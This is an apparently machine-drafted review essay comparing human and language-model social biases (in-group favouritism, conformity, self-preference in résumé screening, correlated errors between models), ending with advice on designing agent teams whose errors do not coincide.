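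These agents need experience before they favour anyone. A language model can favour a fellow Kappa at their first meeting, so that response must come from its training, most likely from human text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are" and found patterns of group bias similar to people's. According to Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, they also fine-tuned GPT-2 seven times on versions of a partisan dataset. The full dataset increased the bias, but removing the sentences that praised the writer's own side or attacked the other kept it about as low as in the original GPT-2, or lower.

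This is good evidence that a model can learn group bias from text, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and how a model completes sentences may not predict how it treats other agents. A stronger test would pretrain a model on text with very little group favouritism. If it still favoured fellow Kappas at the first meeting, that would be strong evidence against the inheritance account. A simpler explanation might then be that models respond more favourably when two labels in the prompt match. Replacing the groups with something irrelevant, such as the colour of each agent's ticket, would test that.

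If models do inherit this bias from human text, it is also not permanent. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 presumably learned from such text too, yet the label alone hardly affected them. Fine-tuning may have removed the response, but Chen's experiment can't show the cause.

### Following peers of the same kind

Group labels can also change which answers an agent accepts. In a 1990 version of Asch's experiment, people conformed to a wrong majority 32% of the time without group labels, 58% when the majority was from their own group, and 8% when it was from the other group. Soffer and colleagues added group labels to the test described earlier, in which 12 open models conformed to a wrong majority 13.3% of the time without labels.

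| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The evidence that models follow their own family more is weak. The rise in conformity from 13.3% to 16.4% is not statistically significant, though 10 of the 12 models moved in that direction. It becomes significant without Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed far more than the others when there were no labels and less with any label, but dropping a model after seeing the results is a weak basis for a conclusion. The fall to 6.9% for a GPT majority is significant. A meaningless Green label lowered conformity even more, so GPT's reputation may not explain the fall.

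Majorities labelled as human did not have significantly less influence than unlabelled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models' training to defer to people kept them from discounting human opinions, or that the models assumed the unlabelled participants were human.

On factual questions, a model should if anything give less weight to its own family, because models from one family are more likely to share mistakes. Conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when one member of the other group gave the right answer. Reasoning before answering removed most of the difference between groups, with conformity at 8.1% when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from the other group.

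*Truth or Tribe* (2026) replaces the labels with similar or dissimilar personas. Soffer and colleagues report that its agents adopted wrong answers more often from peers with similar personas.

In real teams, a peer's label and its writing style usually go together. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) separates them by giving some agents the wrong model name and others a neutral one. An effect that depends on the name is group favouritism, while one that depends on the writing could be self-preference.

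### Preferring one's own writing

The best-known practical test of self-preference uses job applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI became common. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote their own versions of these résumés. The models then acted as recruiters and judged their own versions against the human ones.

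After controlling for content quality, Xu and colleagues found that the major models favoured their own résumés, with self-preference scores of 67% to 82%. These scores come from a measure based on fairness metrics and are not the share of comparisons that a model's own résumés won. The study also counts a score of 28% as self-preference, so the neutral value seems to be zero rather than 50%.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the recruiter's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. If 20% of the human-written résumés made the shortlist, about 25% to 32% of those written with the model would. The disadvantage for human-written résumés was largest in fields such as accounting, sales and finance. These results are simulated, and a real employer might use the model's ranking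 only as a first filter or consider other information as well.

In comparisons between models' résumés, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own versions to those of Llama 3.3 70B (69%) and GPT-4o (28%), but GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own. GPT-4o had scored over 80% against human writing, so it may prefer machine-written résumés in general. *AI–AI bias*, a 2025 *PNAS* paper by Laurito, Davis and colleagues that Soffer and colleagues cite, reports a wider preference among language models for text generated by language models.

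A preference for machine-written text isn't necessarily a bias. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic help with résumés improved applicants' writing and led to more hiring, so employers may also value the polish that models prefer. To show bias, researchers need evidence that the model's preference goes beyond what careful human readers would consider justified.

### Recognition or familiarity

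Xu and colleagues attribute self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to identify text it wrote. They cite a 2024 study which found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 have this ability to some extent and that it contributes to the bias. They reduced models' preference for their own résumés over human ones by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé or by combining its vote with those of smaller models that recognise their own text less well. These reductions only weakly support their explanation, because adding other models' votes would dilute one model's bias whatever its cause.

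A model may not need to recognise its own text to prefer it. It writes by choosing words that it considers likely, so the result is unusually predictable to the same model. One measure of how predictable a text of $n$ words is to a model is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to each word after reading the words before it. If a judge rates predictable text more highly, it will favour its own writing, and perhaps that of similar models, without any notion of who the author is. Such a bias would be independently developed, because it could arise in any system that both writes and judges, whatever text it learned from. People also warm to what is familiar, but a recruiter rarely receives a stack of applications that she wrote herself.

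A model's preference for its own text when it acts as a judge could also come from human ratings. Fine-tuning on these ratings teaches the model which style people like, and this may affect both how it writes and what it approves of. It would then favour its own text because it had inherited the raters' taste.

Researchers could test these explanations separately. If familiarity is the cause, making a human résumé more predictable to the judge without changing its content should reduce its disadvantage, and a false claim about who wrote it should have little effect on its rating. If the judge favours text it attributes to itself, the false claim should change the rating. If the preference comes from the raters' taste, two copies of one pretrained model with different fine-tuning should favour different styles, each matching the preference of that copy's raters.

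## How the causes differ between humans and AI systems

Psychologists studying human bias also have to choose between several explanations of the same behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis* that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. The main theories explain human biases by something people lack, such as time, or something they want, such as acceptance. The table gives the closest counterpart of each cause in a language-model agent. The agent's context is the text the model can read when it answers.

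| Cause in people | Closest machine counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time, memory or attention | Few observations, a limited context, little reasoning before an answer | Developers can often relax these limits |
| Treating others' answers as evidence | Other agents' answers in the context | Merely mentioning an option can have much of the same effect |
| Wanting acceptance | Training on answers that people approved of | The other agents can't give or withhold that approval |
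| Justifying an earlier choice | A record of the choice in the context | Without the record, the agent has nothing to justify |
| Attachment to the group | A shared model and a shared transcript | Copies of a model can agree before they exchange a word |

### Limited time, memory and communication

Economists once assumed that people compare all their options and pick the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that people have neither the information nor the computing capacity to do so. Someone selling a house, for example, may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next one comes. The seller can decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, instead of working out the best possible price. Simon also estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations, but that he could examine fewer than 100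 of them by looking only for a clearly winning position.

Lieder and Griffiths turn this idea into a formula. The best rule of thumb $h$ for a person with limited resources is

$$h^*=\arg\max_h\;\big\{\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\big\}$$

where $u$ is the value of the result and the cost covers the time and mental effort spent on it. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points. A careful method is right 95% of the time and costs 2 points of effort, so it yields 7.5 points on average. A quick method is right 85% of the time and costs 0.5 points, so it yields 8. The quick method is better, although it makes three times as many errors. People don't do this calculation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have already found good rules for most decisions, but they also write that it is too early to say how close people come to the ideal.

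Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, compares the limits people face with those machines face. People have one lifetime of experience, one brain, and no way to copy its contents into another. GPT-3 learned from more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person over 5,000 years to speak, and developers can copy what one system has learned directly into another. Griffiths therefore expects AI to resemble people mainly where it works under the same constraints.

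This explains why the hiring game produces such similar results in people and models. However much text a model has read, it gets only 40 results about the four groups. Teams of agents that exchange short messages are also limited in how much they can communicate, as human teams are. People can't remove that limit, but software could give every agent all the facts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, doing so helped far more than discussion.

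Memory differs more between humans and AI agents. Agents in the naming game remembered five meetings because the experimenters chose that number, and each memory stayed exact until the software deleted it, whereas human memories fade and change. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, which introduces the CogMir tests, shows one consequence in a test where fifteen agents passed a story from one to the next. When people do this, the story usually gets shorter, but the agents made it longer. Each agent had the whole previous version in its context, so it did not lose details by forgetting them. Manual checks still found that the meaning had changed in 45.5% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 9.5% for GPT-4, although the prompt told the agents to paraphrase, which invites some change.

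If a model is biased because it does too little computation, more reasoning should reduce the bias. Reasoning roughly halved conformity in Soffer and colleagues' test, but it did not reliably reduce anchoring in Kraishan's. Limited computation may therefore explain part of the conformity, but it explains the anchoring poorly.

### Evidence from others and the wish for acceptance

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two motives for following a majority, which they called informational influence (the others may be right) and normative influence (the others may disapprove). They had 101 students judge the lengths of lines, as in Asch's experiment. Each student first heard or saw three other people's answers, which were wrong on 24 of the 36 judgments.

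Students who sat face to face with the others made 7.08 errors in the majority's direction on average. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. Anonymity shouldn't remove informational influence, so this result suggests that informational influence caused much of the conformity. However, some students behind the partitions didn't realise that their answers were anonymous, and may still have wanted approval. In a third version, also with partitions, Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. This gave the students a reason to be accurate, but they made 12.47 errors on average, more than twice as many as without the prize. Seven of the 15 students mentioned feeling an obligation to the group.

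Asch's volunteers gave different reasons for yielding to the majority. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reports that some quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Others didn't want to spoil the experiment, or thought that disagreeing revealed a defect they had to hide.

An AI agent can follow a majority without worrying about social consequences. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no memory and no relationships to lose, yet the stronger models moved towards whatever letter most of the others supported. Having the other agents' answers in the input was enough to cause this shift. This looks more like informational than normative influence, but the resemblance is loose. Informational influence means accepting an answer as evidence about reality, and the letters had no meaning, so they couldn't be evidence of anything.

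The closest thing to normative influence in AI systems is fine-tuning on human approval, which can make a model more agreeable. A person who wants acceptance responds to people who might reject her, whereas a fine-tuned model was rewarded during training and may agree with any message that resembles those it saw then. Researchers could adapt Deutsch and Gerard's experiment by telling agents that nobody will see their answers. If conformity fell, the models would at least distinguish between public and private answers as people do, though they might have learned this from human text without wanting acceptance.

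### Where the responses diverge

CogMir repeats Asch's test on seven models from 2023 and 2024. The other participants are scripts, and the comparison with people relies on earlier studies. Some questions are easy, such as which country New York is in. Others have no known answer, such as the weather on a particular day in 2027. The table shows how often each model chose the majority's answer when all seven other participants agreed and when one dissented. On the easy questions, the majority was wrong and the dissenter was right.

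| Model | Easy question, all agree | Easy question, one dissents | Unknown answer, all agree | Unknown answer, one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 58.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0% | 36.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.9% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude 2 | 5.1% | 5.8% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 30.5% |
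| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.0% | 19.1% | 31.2% | 92.9% |

*Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* concludes that, averaged over all scenarios, the models conformed about as much as Asch's volunteers, who yielded in 36.8% of their judgments. But that average mixes two different kinds of question. Asch's lines were easy to judge, so the fairest comparison is the first column, where conformity averages only 2%. When asked about the weather in 2027, a model has no evidence except the other answers, so following them isn't clearly a mistake.

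Humans and models differ more clearly in how they respond to a dissenter. Asch's volunteers conformed far less when they had an ally. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority reduced their errors to 9%, so people seem to gain independence just from seeing someone break with the majority. By contrast, five of the seven models conformed more on easy questions when one participant gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues tested newer models and found that an ally made almost no difference when everyone had the same group label.

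The CogMir researchers suggest that the models treat seven identical wrong answers as a likely trick, while one dissenting answer makes the majority look genuine. If so, the models may resist the unanimous group because their training text describes experiments like Asch's, which would mean that even behavior unlike people's can come from human text.

Models may also have one general tendency to use whatever the prompt makes prominent, where psychologists studying humans distinguish respect for expertise from the pull of a recently mentioned word. Gupta and colleagues traced different misleading hints to largely the same few attention heads, and in Yao and colleagues' tests, just naming an option had much of the effect of an expert's claim. This is still a guess, because biases with different causes could involve the same attention heads.

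### Earlier choices and loyal groups

Self-justification is the best-known explanation of escalation. A manager keeps funding a failing project because stopping would mean admitting that the earlier money was wasted. Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested the role of personal responsibility with 240 business students, using an exercise that Barkett and colleagues later gave to o4-mini. The human finding is uncertain, because FORRT's page on the study lists one failed replication and one with mixed results.

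People may also invest more because a larger investment can often recover earlier losses, as Staw (1981) notes in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*. This calculation needs no guilt or pride, so a machine could make it too. Self-justification, by contrast, should make people favour failing projects they chose themselves over those someone else chose. Acting alone, o4-mini slightly favoured the failing division when a predecessor had chosen it. The disputed result for pairs of peers can't settle whether discussion changes this.

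An agent could still defend an earlier choice because its context contains a record of that choice. In human writing, someone who has argued for a plan usually goes on arguing for it, so a model continuing such text may do the same. To test this, researchers could attribute the same earlier arguments to another agent. If the model defended them just as strongly, it would be continuing the text rather than defending the arguments because they were its own.

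Wanting to stay consistent with an earlier answer can also protect people from majority pressure. When Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous students wrote down their own answers before seeing the others', their errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37, even though they knew nobody would collect the sheets. Models may be less likely to keep their earlier answers. In Yao and colleagues' conversational test, fine-tuned models often dropped correct answers after a user objected, even though those answers were still in the conversation.

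Group cohesion is the hardest human cause of bias to find in an AI system. In *Group think*, Janis describes groupthink as a problem of close-knit groups, and one of its main signs is loyalty to policies that are clearly failing. A team of agents can agree just as uncritically for a simpler reason. If all the agents run on the same model, they may misread the evidence in the same way before the discussion starts. Comparing the team's answer with a vote among copies of the model that don't communicate would reveal this.

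Cohesion, or group members' attachment to one another, may not explain much about bad group decisions in people either. A review published by EBSCO cites a 1998 assessment that no research had supported Janis's original model of groupthink. A result resembling groupthink in AI systems is therefore not evidence that the agents are attached to one another.

### A common source or a common problem

Humans and models may make the same mistake because the models learned from text that people wrote, or because both face the same problem, such as having to learn from few, noisy or shared observations. An agent trained without human data shouldn't have the bias if it comes entirely from human text, but should have it if the problem is enough to produce it. In that case, the bias should also depend on details of the task, such as how often an option succeeds and how much the agent explores.

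The second prediction has held up for the bias of choosing too early among equally good groups. The Bayesian learners developed this bias without human data, and sharing results biased them less when they explored more. The common source more plausibly explains favouring one's own group at a first meeting, before there is any experience to learn from.

Biases that models learn from human text may not match people's actual biases, because text about people is not the same as their behaviour. A British Psychological Society article describes a review of 20 psychology textbooks. Sixteen mention that 75% of Asch's volunteers followed the majority at least once, but none mention that 95% defied it at least once. A model that learned about conformity from such books might conform more than real people do. Descriptions of a bias can also teach a model to avoid it. In the CogMir tests, GPT-3.5 showed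 the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, 93.3% of the time. The other six models never did, perhaps because this fallacy is a textbook example.

Both explanations can also apply to the same bias. People have long had to learn from few observations, and their writing reflects the habits they developed. A model may copy these habits and then have to learn from few observations itself.

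To separate the two, researchers could change the problem so that a copied habit no longer fits. Griffiths points out that exploring is worth more when there will be more chances to use what one learns. Suppose a manager knows that 60% of hires from one group succeed and has a uniform prior for another. She can hire only from the known group, which gives $0.6n$ successes on average over $n$ hires. Or she can try the unknown group once and stay with it only if that hire succeeds, which gives

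$$\tfrac12+(n-1)\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot 0.6\right)$$

With four hires, both plans give 2.4 successes. Choosing the known group is better with fewer hires, and trying the other group is better with more. Over 100 hires, trying the other group once adds about three successes. An agent that responds to the problem should therefore explore more when the prompt specifies 100 rounds than when it specifies three, while an agent that repeats a fixed habit should explore about the same amount in both cases. A small adjustment would be weak evidence that the agent is responding to the problem, because people also have reason to explore more when they expect many further choices, and a model could have learned that from them.

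### New content and a learned disposition

A bias about a fictional group may still come from people. If a model in the hiring game comes to prefer Tufas as doctors in one run and Wekis in another, it can't have copied both preferences. But it might have learned from human text to trust early successes, or to expect every group to have its own talents. The model would then have formed a new bias from an inherited disposition.

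The machine-learning term "inductive bias," which Griffiths uses, makes the objection more precise. It means anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. In the hiring game, the data are the results of the 40 hires, and everything else that shapes the model's choices, including what it learned in pretraining, is inductive bias. Inventing the groups removes stereotypes about them but leaves the rest of the inductive bias in place.

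Most experiments with language models are open to this objection. Random winners show that the content isn't copied, but not where the disposition came from. The same is true of agents that agree on a meaningless letter or favour a fellow Kappa. Swapping the instruction data, as Itzhak and colleagues did, helps show which stage of training a bias arises in, but not whether human text or something else at that stage caused it.

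Some experiments used no human data, so the agents can't have learned their biases from it. These include the Bayesian learners, the agents that learned from images and rewards, Gray and colleagues' simulations and the minimal naming game. Information cascades don't require inherited bias either, because the argument assumes agents that reason correctly. A uniform prior is still a programmer's choice, but Gao and Bai tried other priors and choice rules, and sharing still concentrated the hiring, so the result doesn't depend on one such choice. A language model's version of the same bias may still have come from people.

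In the naming game with language models, the group's preference is only partly independent of human biases, because it depends on responses that the models learned in training, which human text may have shaped.

Taken to its limit, the objection also makes the distinction between inherited and independently developed biases useless, because everything a language model learned from human text would count as inherited. Language models learned arithmetic from human text too, but nobody would call a correct sum an inherited human habit. It is more useful to ask whether a disposition would arise without human data. A tendency to repeat what has just worked very likely would, because almost any program that learns from rewards does it. The expectation that a group that failed at medicine will be suited to cleaning is much more specific, and more likely to come from people. The objection is therefore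 most serious for models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which segregated the groups more than independent early luck would explain.

A direct test would train several copies of one model on artificial records of choices instead of human text. Some copies would train on records from programs that explore a lot, and others on records from programs that explore very little. If each copy explored as much as the programs it learned from, models probably learn how much to explore from their training data. If all the copies explored too little, the architecture or training method would be the more likely cause.

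### Whether psychological terms fit machines

Critics have good reason to distrust words such as "conformity" and "groupthink" for machines, because words that describe people often imply a motive. CogMir, for example, groups conformity with "prosocial" biases, which lead people to act in helpful or cooperative ways. The researchers cite a theory from evolutionary psychology that irrational behaviour helped people deal with complex social lives, and argue by analogy that models' tendency to produce false statements gives them social intelligence. But a model that repeats a wrong answer isn't necessarily trying to help anyone, and it didn't evolve under pressure to cooperate.

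Attributing the wrong motive to a model can also lead to the wrong remedy. A secret ballot should help people who conform because they fear rejection. But if a model conforms because one answer letter appears 40 times in its prompt, telling it that the ballot is secret may do nothing. Showing it only the arguments for each option might help.

One argument for the shared vocabulary is that many of its terms describe only behaviour. Deutsch and Gerard counted answers that followed the majority's errors, then asked which of two influences had caused them. A researcher can count a model's answers in the same way without assuming either cause. Using the same word also helps researchers find experiments to borrow. The CogMir researchers discovered the surprising effect of a dissenter on language models by repeating Asch's test. If researchers used a separate vocabulary for machines, they might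 also miss real similarities, such as people and Bayesian learners settling on the same kind of early favourite.

Psychological terms can be applied to AI agents without making claims about causes if they are used to describe what an agent does and which norm it breaks. "Anchoring", "conformity" and "escalation" can all be used this way. "Self-justification" and "loyalty" refer to causes, so using them requires evidence about the cause, which the experiments with agents haven't supplied. "Sycophancy" in ordinary English implies flattering people to gain something from them, but researchers measure how often a model agrees with a user who is wrong, which doesn't require knowing whether the model wants anything.

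## Designing agent teams whose errors do not coincide

Developers often add agents to a team hoping that some will catch the mistakes of others. This works only if the agents make different mistakes. When agents tend to make mistakes on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Why ten agents can be worth fewer than two

Suppose $n$ agents each estimate how many days a project will take, and the team uses the average. Each agent's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two agents have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the summed errors contains $\sigma^2$ once for each agent and $\rho\sigma^2$ once for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

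$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

With independent errors, $\rho$ is 0 and ten agents cut the variance to $0.1\sigma^2$. With $\rho=0.5$, ten agents cut it only to $0.55\sigma^2$, which about 1.8 independent agents would achieve. Adding another thousand agents would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below $0.5\sigma^2$. In general, a team of any size reduces the variance no more than $1/\rho$ independent agents would.

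Adding agents doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If every agent is off by $b$ on average, the team's expected squared error is $b^2$ plus the variance above. Say each agent underestimates by 5 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days. The typical (root mean square) error is 11.2 days for one agent, 5.9 for ten independent agents and 5.1 for a hundred. The team of a hundred would also give nearly the same answer every time, which could make the estimate look trustworthy.

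Voting accuracy has a similar ceiling. Suppose every agent gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, and each independently has an eight-in-nine chance of answering any other question correctly. Each agent is then right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 89% of the time, and no team of these agents can exceed 90%. If all errors were independent, five agents with the same individual accuracy would reach 94%, and larger teams would approach 100%.

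### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other, 349 models answered questions with more options, and the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors.

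More accurate models were also more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy on the first leaderboard would agree on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, and two models each one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74%. On the second leaderboard, agreement rose only from 40% to 45%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

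Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, though, because even two students who have never met may choose the same tempting wrong answer. Strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be mostly on questions with a very tempting wrong answer. These models would then agree more often when they are wrong, even if they were no more alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that "excess" agreement always depends on what researchers assume independent models would do, and on which models and questions they include.

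Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, deal with tempting answers directly. They tested 38 models, including a version of GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they took all the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong and measured the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They then used the other 36 models to estimate how large this share, $A$, would be by chance, and computed

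$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_{\text{chance}}}{1-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

If a pair gives the same wrong answer in 30% of these comparisons and chance predicts 20%, $\kappa$ is 0.125. The actual averages were similar, at 0.141 for pairs whose ordinary answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for pairs whose answers were furthest apart. Choosing models that seem to say different things would therefore not have helped.

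Another measure predicted shared errors better. Tieman and Markou recorded how much a file-compression program saves when it compresses two models' texts together, then removed the part due to which characters the models use. The remainder reflects how the models order their text. $\kappa$ was 0.167 for the pairs most similar by this measure and 0.086 for the least similar. A developer could therefore screen models for shared errors using only ordinary text. But the relationship is weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and meaning), and nobody has yet shown that teams chosen this way make fewer mistakes. Because the main analysis controls for ability, it also does not show whether the overlap in errors still grows as models improve.

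In forecasting, the overlap looks much larger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the formula, three equally accurate models with such errors are equivalent to 1.1 to 1.2 independent forecasters. These correlations can overstate how far the models share a flaw, because unpredictable events also make errors coincide. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, so their errors would be the same every time. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

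For some questions, no vote would have helped. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine. These models are old, and the answer key may be wrong where every model disagrees with it.

### Different base models

Running agents on different models spreads out their mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that ranked real résumés for the same job, each interviewing its top quarter. If all the firms had used one model and interviewed the same people, 75% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If each firm had instead picked its interviewees independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job, so the shared rejections may not all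 have been errors.

The main cost is that the additional models may be worse. Suppose a team averages the estimates of two unbiased agents, and the second agent's typical error is $r$ times as large as the first's. The average beats the first agent alone only if

$$r^2+2\rho r<3$$

If two agents' errors are independent, averaging their estimates equally beats using the better agent alone as long as the other agent's typical error is less than 73% larger. The limit falls to 30% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 11% at 0.8. A developer can relax this limit by giving the better agent more weight, but must know which agent is better. Giving unequal models equal votes can hurt a team's results, as when GPT-5's weaker teammates outvoted it in Pappu and colleagues' tests.

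A team can be diverse without using weaker models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks allow several equally accurate models whose predictions about individual people conflict, and it aims to control how often accurate models fail together. But different models lose their independence when they interact. In naming games played by a mix of models, the stronger model's convention took over.

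### Private answers and limited sharing

The support for private answers comes mostly from theory and from experiments with people. A vote based on private clues avoids the information cascades described earlier, and Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted the majority far better after writing down their own answers. Collecting private answers from agents is easy, since it takes one extra round and the software can hide the others' replies.

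Having agents answer privately before a discussion preserves only the independence they already have. If copies of one model misread a document, they will misread it in private too. Private votes also can't solve a hidden profile, because the agents need one another's facts. The agents should therefore list the facts behind their private answers, so that the discussion can start from those facts instead of a vote count.

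Partial sharing is a similar compromise for agents that learn from results. Gao and Bai found that sharing had both a benefit and a drawback, but they compared full sharing with none, so their results don't show whether partial sharing would keep most of the benefit.

A rough calculation suggests that sharing results even in small circles removes much of the variety in what managers choose. Suppose ten managers choose among ten equally good groups, and each circle of managers that share results settles on one group at random. Ten managers working alone would cover 6.5 different groups on average, five pairs would cover 4.1, and two circles of five would cover only 1.9. Delaying the sharing may work better than restricting who shares. If all the managers first tried several groups on their own, the pooled results would contain evidence about more groups. However, the managers would start more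 slowly because they couldn't learn from one another's early failures.

### An agent whose job is to disagree

*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a dissenter, the Catfish Agent, to teams of agents that answer medical questions. A moderator agent first judges how hard the case is. For a case of medium difficulty, it recruits specialist agents, which give independent first diagnoses and can then comment over several rounds. The Catfish Agent looks for overlooked diagnoses and poorly supported reasoning. It objects gently when agreement is tentative and forcefully when the group agrees quickly and uncritically.

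| Version, on hard MedQA questions | Accuracy | Medium cases in which no agent commented |
|---|---|---|
| No dissenter | 36% | 62% |
| Dissenter advises the moderator only | 39% | 52% |
| Dissenter joins the specialists only | 44% | 33% |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 23% |
| Both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 17% |

All the agents ran on GPT-4o. Without the dissenter, the specialists were silent in most of the medium cases even though each had first made an independent diagnosis, so private answers don't guarantee a real discussion. The percentages in the last column are each based on only 30 to 43 cases. Adding an agent that comments also reduces silence almost by definition.

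It is less clear that silence caused the errors. In MedAgents, an earlier system that Wang and colleagues examined, the agents agreed silently on 64.0% of the MedQA questions and in 61.9% of the failures, so silent agreement was no more common among the failures than among the questions overall. The dissenter may have helped by making the system reason for longer. A fair test would compare it with an extra agent that comments without being told to disagree.

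The choice of questions also favoured the dissenter. The benchmark's developers selected hard questions partly by how models had performed on them. GPT-4o working alone got only 9% right on the set from PubMedQA, whose questions are normally answered yes, no or maybe. A team's first answer to such questions is usually wrong, so almost any pressure to change it will help.

Suppose a dissenter gets a team to correct 30% of its wrong answers and abandon 10% of its right ones. A team that starts out 36% right improves to 52%, but one that starts out 85% right falls to 81%. This dissenter helps only teams that start out right less than 75% of the time. Li and colleagues' hostile agents reached a correct majority less often than cooperative ones, which suggests that constant contradiction does harm. A developer should therefore use the dissenter only when the team's first answer is unreliable.

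### Managers and chairs

In many agent teams, a manager reviews the work and can send it back. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested the effect of this power. Teams of five agents used product listings and customer reviews to write business reports on 43 gaming laptops. Each laptop got one report from a flat team, whose manager could only comment, and one from a hierarchical team, whose manager could demand up to two revisions. The models, prompts and data were otherwise the same.

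A panel of five language models rated the flat teams' reports slightly higher than the hierarchical teams' for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and clarity. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The two kinds of team wrote indistinguishable first drafts. A typical revision kept 88% of the previous draft, but softened its claims and added qualifications. The writers seem to have responded to the manager's criticism by sounding less certain, without reconsidering the analysis.

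This is useful evidence against revisions based on a manager's general impression, but it concerns the quality of reports, not bias or shared errors. People also may not notice the difference, since two human raters preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, about what chance would give. Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when the manager can verify the work. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't show it because 85 of the 86 reports already stated every product specification correctly. Still, a failed check gives the writer something definite to correct, so it is a better reason to request a revision than a manager's opinion.

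Authority can affect decisions much more strongly. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. One agent chaired the meeting and made the decision. Only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed between runs, while the case reports and risk assessments stayed the same. The department discussed each case three times under each type of chair.

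| Chair | Runs with a decision to operate now | Cases in which all three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The autocratic and avoidant chairs were much more consistent, but mainly because they gave nearly every patient the same answer. A chair that ignored the patients and randomly chose immediate surgery 93% of the time would also agree with itself across three runs about 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was no higher for these chairs than for the chair without a persona. "Bias" here means a shift from the decisions of the chair without a persona. Bai, Zhang and Wang did not grade the decisions as right or wrong, and most of the difference was in whether to operate immediately or do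 more tests first.

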